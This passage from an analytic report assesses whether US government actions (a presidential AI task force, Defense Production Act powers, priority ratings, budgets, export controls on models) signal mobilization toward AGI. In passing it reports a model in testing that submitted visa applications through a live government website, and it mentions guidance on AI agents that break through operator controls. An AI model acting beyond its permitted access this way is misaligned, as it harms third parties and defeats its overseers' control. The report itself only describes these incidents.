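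The type of presidential document is a weak indicator of mobilization. The US government publishes executive orders in the Federal Register, but a president can keep a national security memorandum secret. These memoranda are numbered, so a gap in the public series can reveal that a secret one exists, though not what it is about. Neither kind of document can provide money, and executive orders normally end with a clause making them subject to available appropriations. Sentences that give a named official a task and a deadline are more useful indicators.

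Four tests help in judging a new body:

- **Who leads it?** A full-time manager with experience of large projects suggests that the government wants something built. A committee of officials who keep their other jobs suggests coordination.
- **To whom does it report?** A short line to the head of government helps a body overrule ministries.
- **Does it have its own money?** Without it, a body can write reports but can hardly build anything.
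- **Can it give orders to labs or agencies?** The best evidence is an order that somebody did not want to follow, and what happened next.

The Manhattan Project under General Groves passed all four tests in 1942. Groves worked on it full time, answered to a small committee of senior officials, had money, and held the AAA priority rating. The first two tests are easier to pass than the other two, and a body set up to slow AGI down could pass them as easily as one set up to build it.

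### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. According to the post reproduced in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. That task could include both racing to develop superintelligence and supervising its development.

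Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. As director, Clayton puts together much of the secret intelligence budget, which might fund a hidden program. But he is a securities lawyer by background, and he and the other members have large organizations to run, so the Force looks like a coordinating committee.

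The Force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but this does not show what they want from it. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a divided cabinet. Wiles and Bessent have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models at the Commerce Department, while Michael and the presidential adviser David Sacks worry that oversight could slow development. Kupor told Curi that "we need to win", but also that the Force might recommend splitting AI regulation among several agencies. A government about to direct a single AGI program would have little reason to divide authority that way.

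A president cannot appropriate funds, so a body he creates by announcement, such as the Force, depends at first on what its members' agencies can lend it. A 1944 law generally bars agencies created this way from using other agencies' funds for more than a year without approval from Congress. If the Force outlasts its first assignment, a request for its own budget line would be a much better sign of ambition than its name.

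The Force's power to give orders became an issue within a week, when Anthropic told the government that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The Force's leaders responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. Their statement said, "This notification and remediation process is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It applied to all AI companies but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Because Anthropic had already volunteered the information, the statement didn't show what the Force could do to a company that refused.

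The government's next steps were milder than the statement. The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and put Michael in charge of designing a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On October 16, three federal agencies published guidance on handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls. The practices in the guidance are voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force's members do have powers of their own. The FTC can sue companies that mislead customers and the Pentagon can withhold contracts, but neither power would let the Force tell a lab what to train.

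The Force's agenda so far is mostly supervisory. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord with industry. A body planning a national AGI project would more likely begin by asking how much compute the country could pool and who would run it.

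Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) points to another aim, keeping regulation light. Light regulation may well speed up the labs, but it is not by itself a sign that the government is mobilizing.

The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then, until February 12, 2027, to complete its work. Recommendations to appoint a program director, ask Congress for money or combine the labs' compute would change the assessment that the Force is a supervisor. A plan for reporting rules and audits would confirm it.

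### The September order and the accord

Five days before announcing the Force, Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Renaming the technology is not itself mobilization, but it makes signs of mobilization harder to find in official documents. Before the order, a budget line for "superintelligence" would have been striking, because officials rarely used the word and it meant something far beyond ordinary software. Now such a line could fund a chatbot at a tax office. Use of the phrase in federal documents will therefore jump after September 2026 for reasons unrelated to AGI, and searches for "artificial intelligence" will miss new programs.

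The administration presented the order together with an accord between Trump and six AI companies. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. However, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

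Legal force would strengthen the accord, but it would still be a commitment to supervision, because the companies promised to check their own work. In an accord that prepared for mobilization, they would promise resources, such as a share of their chips, staff on loan to a joint project, or early access to model weights for government researchers to build on.

### The Pentagon strategy and NSPM-11

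The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 has more practical force, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was giving orders to his own department. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a responsible leader and deadlines. They included work on drone swarms, AI agents for planning military operations, and chatbots for the department's roughly three million staff. The memorandum also called for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the models.

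Anthropic rejected that last demand, refusing to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon broke with the company and labeled it a supply-chain risk. The government was willing to hurt a leading lab to get its way, so the memorandum clearly was a commitment. But the dispute was over how the military could use a finished product. It shows the government acting as a customer with unusual leverage. A government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would have had good reason to maintain a close relationship with Anthropic.

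The January memorandum has a classified annex, which could contain almost anything. The annex is weak evidence of mobilization because Pentagon strategies often have a secret part, for instance to describe weapons or an enemy's weaknesses. A classified annex to a civilian document, such as an Energy Department plan for scientific computing, would be more unusual.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of June 2026 covers the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories as well as the military. It accompanied an executive order on testing frontier models, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The assignments in the memorandum, as summarized in Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in government, belong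 to several levels of state involvement:

| Assignment under NSPM-11 | Responsible | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Buy frontier models faster | Pentagon | Customer |
| Set baseline security practices for national security agencies' AI | National Security Agency (NSA) and others | Customer |
| Help willing companies with testing, staff vetting, security research and data center protection | NSA | Partner |
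| Plan the computing power that national security agencies need | White House budget and science offices, with the Energy Department and Pentagon | Customer, or more, depending on scale |
| Create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts | Federal personnel office | Any level |
| Give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI | Director of national intelligence | Any level |

The computing plan is the assignment to watch most closely. Its stated purpose is to let agencies *run* advanced AI, which they would need to do even if the government were only a heavy customer. A later request under the plan for enough chips to *train* a frontier model would be hard to explain as ordinary purchasing. The expert reserve is also ambiguous, because the government could use its members to test models or to build them.

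The memorandum also limits the NSA's help to "willing" companies and does not put the agency in charge of their research. A later directive that made such cooperation compulsory would move the government toward the director level.

Formal assignments do not always predict which agencies will act. Horizon notes that NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, yet within weeks Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The Treasury went from having very little to do with AI security to being a leading agency on it in only a few months. Agencies may also lack the capacity to carry out their assignments. The June order gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency several major tasks after it had lost about a third of its staff in a year, and it was on its third acting director. A ministry that gains many duties but no new staff is probably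 not running a crash program.

The memorandum calls for several products, including a joint AI security strategy that the national security adviser must review before publication. Whether these products appear, and how much funding they receive, will be better evidence of mobilization than the original list of tasks. If the deadlines pass and nothing appears, the cause could as easily be neglect as secrecy.

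### The committee that Congress required

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a government AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project and give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. That would have been a clear commitment, because multiyear contracts bind future budgets.

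A year later Congress took a much smaller step in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee studies where advanced AI is heading, including the technologies that could lead to AGI, compares the progress of rival countries, and proposes how the military should adopt and control such systems.

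The committee does well on leadership, because the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff head it. Its report to the defense committees of Congress is due on January 31, 2027. But the act gave it no program to run and no authority over the labs, and the committee expires at the end of 2027. Its existence shows that Congress takes AGI seriously enough to want a military assessment, but that is a long way from wanting to build AGI. A large program may or may not follow a planning committee.

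The committee's report could still matter a great deal because of its timing. It is due one day before the legal deadline for the president's next budget request, February 1, 2027, and less than two weeks before the Force's 120 days end. Presidents often miss the budget deadline, but all three documents could still appear within a few weeks of each other. An observer could then check whether the budget request includes money for the other two.

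### How money moves from request to contract

A dedicated US program normally passes through several stages, and each has a public part and a part that can stay secret.

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The president proposes spending, usually early in the year | Budget books that describe individual programs | Secret programs, which may appear only as code names or inside larger totals |
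| Authorization | The annual defense act permits programs and sets conditions | The act, funding tables, committee reports | A classified annex |
| Appropriation | A separate law provides the money | The law and an explanatory statement | Another classified annex |
| Transfer | The Pentagon moves money between accounts | Many of the notices to Congress | Notices about secret programs |
| Contract | An agency commits money to a supplier | Daily announcements of Pentagon contracts of $7.5 million or more; a public database | Secret contracts and some orders under existing agreements |

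Congress can authorize a program without appropriating any money for it, so news that an AGI project had been authorized would not mean it had funding. The strongest public sign of mobilization would be the same program appearing under a recognizable name in a budget request, then in an appropriation, and then in contracts. That process takes a year or more, so a government in a hurry would look for ways around it.

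Classified annexes can hide a program's purpose and cost, but they can hide only so much spending, because the government publishes the total intelligence budget each year. For fiscal 2026 it requested $115.5 billion, with $81.9 billion for the national intelligence program and $33.6 billion for the military one. Berg and Ho's lower figure for a crash AGI program is $122 billion a year. Paying for all of that from the intelligence budget would more than double the published total, which many people would notice. A secret program costing $2 billion would be easy to hide in that total. That is enough for a serious research effort using somebody else's data centers, but not for building the largest ones.

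A president could start a program within weeks, well before any appropriation, by moving money between Pentagon accounts, much as the atomic bomb was paid for out of general army funds. Congress allows these transfers up to an annual limit, which has been between $6 billion and $8 billion in recent years. The Pentagon has to inform the relevant committees, and for larger changes it usually asks for their approval first, so a few members of Congress and their staff would probably know about the program.

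The amount obligated under a contract, meaning the money the government has legally committed, is a better indicator than the contract's ceiling, which only limits how much the government can order. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, but it committed just under $2 million when it signed OpenAI's. Adding up the four ceilings would have given a total of $800 million that the government had not yet decided to spend. Large ceilings can also hide growth, because new work under an existing agreement may attract less attention than a new contract would. Under a 2022 cloud agreement the Pentagon can order up to $9 billion of services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and under a 2025 agreement the army can buy up to $10 billion of software and services from Palantir, a data-analysis company.

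### What governments spend on AI

No official figure covers everything the US government spends on AI, and much of what officials call AI has little to do with AGI. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. For fiscal 2027, it requested more than $50 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its office for drones and other autonomous systems. The group's budget the year before was about $225 million. Much of the increase depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill.

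A jump from $225 million to more than $50 billion suggests a crash program, but the money is for drones. Drones mostly need cheap airframes, batteries, radios and software small enough to run on board, and building a fleet of them brings AGI no closer. The spending could easily be mistaken for an AGI program because "autonomous" and "AI" appear together throughout the defense budget. The $450 million that Congress provided in July 2025 for autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding doesn't bring AGI closer either. The 2025 law also gave Cyber Command $250 million to expand its AI work. That work is closer to what frontier labs do, but the sum is very small compared with the cost of a frontier data center.

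The public can see the intelligence agencies' total budget but almost nothing about their spending on AI. An unexplained rise of $20 billion or $30 billion in that total would deserve attention, although satellites, which are expensive, could also explain it.

China publishes less about its budget, and its state money reaches companies by more routes. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The third phase of the national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). In 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) in financing over five years. Also that year, the government announced a venture fund intended to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies.

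Adding these Chinese figures together and comparing the sum with an American appropriation would be misleading. The bank's promise is largely loans and other financing that it expects companies to repay, while the funds buy shares over many years and get part of their money from banks and state companies. Announced targets are also unreliable. By early 2020, Chinese officials had set up government investment funds with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan, but the funds had raised less than half of that. A better sign of mobilization would be a change in how the money moves, such as several state funds and banks suddenly financing one lab, or companies having to give up control of their computing clusters to receive funding.

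### Why private money weakens the sign

The federal government had to pay for almost all of the Manhattan Project because no company in 1942 would have built a uranium enrichment plant for its own customers. Anyone who saw the true federal budget would have known about the program. AI companies, by contrast, already pay for most of what an AGI project would need. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Using the low end of each range, the total is about $490 billion, twice Berg and Ho's figure for a project with Apollo-scale funding. Some of that spending is for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and sites abroad, but most of the growth is for AI.

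The Pentagon's $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026 is less than 3% of that sum. The gap is also large in China, where a single e-commerce company, Alibaba, said in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the national AI fund.

Private spending makes government budgets a less reliable indicator of mobilization. A government could direct the use of data centers that companies had already built, so the absence of a large appropriation is no longer good evidence that it is staying out. Officials may also announce huge sums that include no public money. In January 2025, Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centers for OpenAI, at the White House, but the money was to come from private investors.

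A government can also support the labs in ways that barely show up in its budget. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already awarded the company but not yet handed over. Loan guarantees are even harder to spot, because US budget rules record them at their expected cost to the government. A guarantee of $100 billion in data center loans with expected losses of 5% would appear as $5 billion. OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a government backstop for data center financing in November 2025, then withdrew it after a public outcry, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. If a later administration offered a guarantee during a market crash, it might only be trying to protect lenders. A guarantee offered in good times, on condition that construction speed up, would be a commitment to getting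 AGI sooner.

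## Emergency powers over industry

Within weeks, a president can require a factory to fill government orders before others, while Congress can take a year or more to fund a new program. The main law granting this power is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the start of the Korean War. Presidents have since used it so widely that Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention for administrations of both parties. A few of its powers would still be strong evidence of mobilization if a president used them on AI chips.

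### What the Act allows

The original Act had seven powers. Congress let four lapse in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. So no president today can use the Act to seize a data center. The remaining powers are in Titles I, III and VII.

Title I covers priorities and allocations. The priorities power lets the government require a company to accept its order and fill it before other customers' orders. The allocations power lets it decide who gets a material, service or facility. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce, that national defense depends on it, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without serious disruption to that market. Governments have rarely used allocation since the Cold War, but in April 2020 the federal disaster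 agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies. The president usually must first issue a formal determination. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Congress must receive written notice of loans or guarantees totaling more than $50 million, and that purchases and subsidies above that amount need an act of Congress. The president can waive many of these conditions in a national emergency.

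Title VII lets the government demand information. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, according to a Pentagon release carried by Newsroom America. The reporting rules in the 2023 executive order on AI rested on the same power and are the best-known use of the Act on frontier AI so far.

Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors coordinate with the government's approval and gain a defense against antitrust suits. Frontier labs could use one to pool their chips or to slow down together. The president must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Trump used that wording in a memorandum to the defense secretary on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity,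 supply chains*. The memorandum was about munitions and supply chains, but a similar one about AI would be worth close attention.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed in October and November 2025. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records that Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 extended them again to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Division A*. As of November 30, Congress had not passed another extension of government funding, though Trapnell expected one (*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). In early December 2026, the government can still use all of these powers, but without a new law it will lose those covering priorities, allocations, payments and compulsory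 surveys within days. The authority for voluntary agreements does not expire.

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. A government running a crash program through the Act would have good reason to keep it from lapsing. The government let the Act lapse for weeks in 2025, which is mild evidence that no such program depended on it then.

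A House bill would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It passed committee 41–0 in April 2026. If it becomes law, a president who wants priority for AI chips would probably have to declare a national emergency first, and such declarations are public.

### How a DX-rated order for AI chips would work

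Government orders under Title I carry a priority rating. A DO rating puts an order ahead of all unrated ones, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders as well. In its 2024 report, the US-China Commission recommended that Congress direct the defense secretary to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the commission's proposed AGI project would have national priority. This recommendation is the clearest public statement of what to look for. Its wording could cover memory, servers, cooling equipment and transformers as well as chips.

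Suppose that the Pentagon wanted 100,000 AI chips by June for a government training cluster. The order would go through these steps, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training course from the Commerce Department office that runs the system, sets out in general form:

1. The defense secretary determines in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense, and the secretary or deputy secretary approves the DX rating. Nobody below them currently does this.
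2. A contracting officer sends the chipmaker an order with the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
3. The chipmaker has ten working days to accept or reject the order in writing. If it normally sells such chips, it has to accept, and it cannot charge more than it would for a comparable order. If it cannot meet the date, it has to offer the earliest one it can.
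4. The chipmaker delays unrated and DO orders where they conflict with the DX order.
5. The chipmaker puts the same rating on its own orders to American suppliers of parts, and they pass it on to theirs.

The rating has no legal force outside the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024). This limits its effect on the supply of AI chips, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan and much of the memory they need comes from South Korea. TSMC's factories in Arizona would have to comply, since foreign ownership does not exempt them. So would Nvidia, which is based in California and could fill a rated order with chips it had promised to another customer. In the short run, a DX rating would change who gets finished chips more than it would increase the number available.

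At first only a few officials and the chipmaker's managers would know about the order. After a few weeks, people who handle orders at dozens of suppliers could have seen a DX rating, but they would not necessarily know what the order was for. Customers do not have to give suppliers the number of the main government contract, and the code that follows the rating identifies only a broad program, such as A1 for aircraft or A7 for electronic and communications equipment. A circuit-board maker with a DX-A7 order could not tell from the rating and code whether the boards were for an AI cluster or a radar. The government would reveal more if it created a new code for AI, because the list of codes is part of a published regulation.

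Other customers would notice that their chips were late. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) guidance protects a supplier that has followed the rules from claims over such delays, so a cloud company might not be compensated. AI chips have been scarce for years, so lateness alone is weak evidence of a priority order. In an ordinary shortage, though, a customer can usually pay more to get chips sooner. If several large buyers couldn't get their chips at any price, while the factories' output had not fallen, a priority order would be a plausible explanation.

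An order for a large share of Nvidia's annual output would probably also be hard to keep from investors, though one for a few thousand chips could go undisclosed. When the government restricted Nvidia's exports of AI chips by letter in August 2022, the company disclosed it in a regulatory filing within days.

### How often the government uses these powers

The Pentagon puts priority ratings on about 400,000 contracts a year, and suppliers pass them down on roughly 400,000 more orders. The rating clause is standard in Pentagon contracts, so a DO rating on a Pentagon purchase of AI chips is about as likely whether or not the government is mobilizing for AGI (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

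Presidential action under the Act is also common. In 2026, Trump signed an order in March extending authority over energy payments to the energy secretary, several determinations on energy in April, the memorandum on munitions in June, and an order in September giving similar authority to the interior secretary. He therefore acted in four of the seven months from March to September. If this rate is typical, the chance of at least one such action in any given month without mobilization is about 57%. Even if mobilization made an action certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8, so the headline "Trump invokes the Defense Production Act" is very weak evidence of mobilization.

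DX ratings are much rarer and have mostly gone to programs such as nuclear missiles and missile defense. In 2007 the Pentagon gave one to the armored MRAP trucks it was rushing to Iraq to protect troops from roadside bombs. No DX rating for AI hardware had become public by early December 2026.

Any likelihood ratio for a DX rating is a guess, because there are no AI cases to count. Without mobilization, the chance of a rating in a given year might be 2%, since a war or a chip shortage could lead the Pentagon to want AI hardware urgently for weapons. With mobilization, it might be only 30%, because a government could instead get chips by making a deal with the labs. These guesses give a ratio of 15 if a rating is issued and about 0.7 if none is, so the absence of a rating is only weak evidence against mobilization.

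### Grid equipment and energy money

Two of the April determinations look more relevant to AGI than the rest because they address obstacles that a government preparing to build enormous data centers would want to remove. One found that the constrained electric grid was a growing threat to national defense, and declared grid equipment and its supply chains essential. The other found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up large energy projects needed for national defense (Sofi 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*).

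Almost any government with America's power problems would do the same. In the grid region that stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, companies plan data centers with 48.5 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. Customers' bills help pay for the region's auctions for future power supply. The region's independent market monitor calculated that revenue in one auction would have been about 40% lower without existing and forecast data centers. The region also has half of the country's aluminum capacity and almost a third of its steel capacity, so the military has its own reasons to worry about the grid.

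The Energy Department's spending gives a better idea of the government's priorities. It is drawing on $1 billion that Congress set aside for the DPA in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists most of the awards, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) adds the refineries:

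| Project | Maximum DPA money |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| Oil refineries | $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| Transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

Of this $742 million, only the $50 million for transmission goes directly to the grid. That project should add 290 megawatts of capacity, about 4% of what Berg and Ho's national training cluster would need. The coal plants could also power data centers, but a coal export terminal cannot. Roll Call points out that officials announced several of the awards alongside Republican candidates in close races shortly before the midterm elections. According to Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, the department was also looking to replace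 an expiring Biden-era grid grant. Elections, fuel prices and the expiring grant are enough to explain the spending, even if AGI played no part.

The determinations also leave technology companies responsible for securing their own power. In March, large technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy their own power and pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need. Less than three months after the determinations, New York Governor Kathy Hochul halted new hyperscale data centers in the state for a year. The determinations allow federal payments for equipment but do not cancel a state's moratorium. If the president tried to override a moratorium for a named AI site, that would be a much stronger sign of mobilization than another payment for transformers.

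The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for DPA payments in fiscal 2027, more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion that the Congressional Research Service counts since fiscal 2020. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The remaining $11.6 billion is enough to fund a substantial program for chips or data centers, so the detailed budget lines are worth checking.

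### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against a frontier lab, Anthropic, in a dispute over the company's bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to drop both bans. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon said it might cancel the contract, label the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the DPA to make it comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be labeling the company a security risk while treating its models as essential to national security.

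The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label. The label is meant to protect military systems from products that an enemy might sabotage, and it can stop contractors from using a company's products in Pentagon work. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

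Whether the DPA would have worked is unclear. Companies must accept rated orders for things they normally supply, on terms no worse than those for comparable unrated orders. Anthropic could have argued that it did not normally supply Claude without those two restrictions. The government could have answered that it wanted the same product as other customers and objected only to the contract. The Pentagon never issued the order, so the courts did not have to decide.

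The threat shows that senior officials see the Act as a possible way to control a frontier lab, which makes later use of it somewhat more likely. But Hegseth did not demand Anthropic's chips or tell its researchers what to train, and an order to train a new model for the state would have gone much further.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The government can also use export controls, rather than the DPA, to stop a lab from releasing a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles priority ratings, also administers these controls. It can require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad, and giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export too.

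On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, including access by the company's own foreign staff. An online service cannot easily identify foreign users from their accounts and payment cards, so Anthropic withdrew both models altogether for 19 days, until July 1.

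The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI agreed. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argued that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, regardless of the June order's wording. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework worked.

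The June episode shows that the government could act against a leading lab within days, with no appropriation and little public explanation. But it used that power to hold back existing models, so it was supervising the lab rather than directing its work. A mobilizing government could use the same power to keep a model from the public so that state researchers could use it to build the next one. In that case, cleared staff would keep their access while everyone else lost it, and the chips that had served customers would go to research. The models returned to ordinary customers in less than three weeks, which counts against that explanation.

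### Decisions that point away from mobilization

In August 2026 the White House cut its list of critical and emerging technologies from 18 categories to 14. It removed data centers, advanced cloud services, batteries and grid integration, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. Agencies use the list when writing export controls, screening foreign investment, vetting research proposals and setting research budgets. A government that saw data centers as central to a national AGI program would normally want them on the list.

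The change is a weak counter-indicator. Data centers are an established commercial product, and officials may want the list to focus on technologies that still need research. The list is also a poor guide to the president's priorities, since grid integration was removed only four months after Trump declared grid equipment essential to national defense.

An electricity emergency order in October 2026 also points away from mobilization. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary changes during an emergency to how power is generated and delivered. Under the October order, large users could be told to switch to back-up power. A government that put AGI first would protect AI data centers' supply even when other users faced shortages.

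This evidence is also modest, because a data center with enough generators could keep a training run going and because such orders are fairly common. The Energy Department issued similar ones covering data centers during a winter storm in January 2026, and since May 2025 it has repeatedly used the same power to keep old coal plants open. A future order would be more informative if it exempted a few named data centers but required similar ones nearby to disconnect, because that would reveal which computing the government considered most important.

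### Which uses would mean mobilization

| Use of power | How common it is | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| DO rating on a Pentagon order for chips | Ratings on hundreds of thousands of contracts a year | Routine purchasing |
| Determination or payment for energy, minerals or munitions | Many times a year | Routine industrial policy |
| Compulsory survey of AI companies | Surveys are common; the 2023 order is the main AI case | Supervision |
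| Export controls on a finished model | June 2026 | Supervision, unless the state keeps using the model to build another |
| Voluntary agreement among frontier labs | Occasional in other industries | Racing if they pool chips, slowing if they limit training |
| DX rating for AI chips | None public | Probable mobilization if the chips are for training |
| Order to train a model for the state | None public | Mobilization |
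| Allocation of chips among labs | None public; allocation is rare in any industry | State direction, either to race or to slow down |

A DX rating for chips should count as an indicator only if the chips are for training, because the Pentagon might urgently want chips just to run AI models it had already bought. The size of the order and where the chips are delivered would help distinguish the two uses. A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips at one site or at a few sites with fast connections, whereas chips for running models can go to many bases and commercial data centers.

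When a government allocates chips, where they go matters most. Moving them from three labs to a fourth would suggest that it is racing to build AGI, while leaving them idle would suggest that it is trying to slow AGI down.

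## Computing capacity reserved for the state

Government computing capacity is a sign of mobilization for AGI when a state holds, or could quickly take, enough of it to train a frontier model. Owning supercomputers is not a sign in itself, because most large governments already run them for weather forecasts, weapons research and other science. A government can use a priority order to get chips before other buyers, but it also needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity to run them.

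### Ways to hold compute

| Way of holding compute | What outsiders can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own supercomputers | Budget lines, tenders, rankings of the fastest machines | Intelligence agencies' machines; much of what the others run |
| Leased private capacity | Contract notices, companies' reports to investors | The number of chips and their location |
| Classified cloud regions, which cloud companies run for secret work | Investment announcements, building and power permits | Which agency uses them, and for what |
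| Companies' data centers on federal land | Land leases, environmental permits, utility filings | Any side agreement on government use |
| A legal claim on private machines in an emergency | The law itself | Plans for using it |

The government's emergency claim on computing capacity is weaker than it may look. Its power to requisition the means of generating energy under the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1953, though a note by Berg and Ho describes it as still in force. The Act's allocation power might still let a president direct scarce computing services to a state project, but observers would see no sign of this until someone used the power.

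In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for US government customers across its top secret, secret and ordinary government cloud regions, with construction starting in 2026. It would be normal cloud business for many agencies to share this capacity across many sites. If most of it went to one site with one user, it would be enough to train a large model in secret.

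### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and it spans all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories (Department of Energy, *DOE Genesis Mission Launched*, 2026). It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026), a goal a government could reach without AGI.

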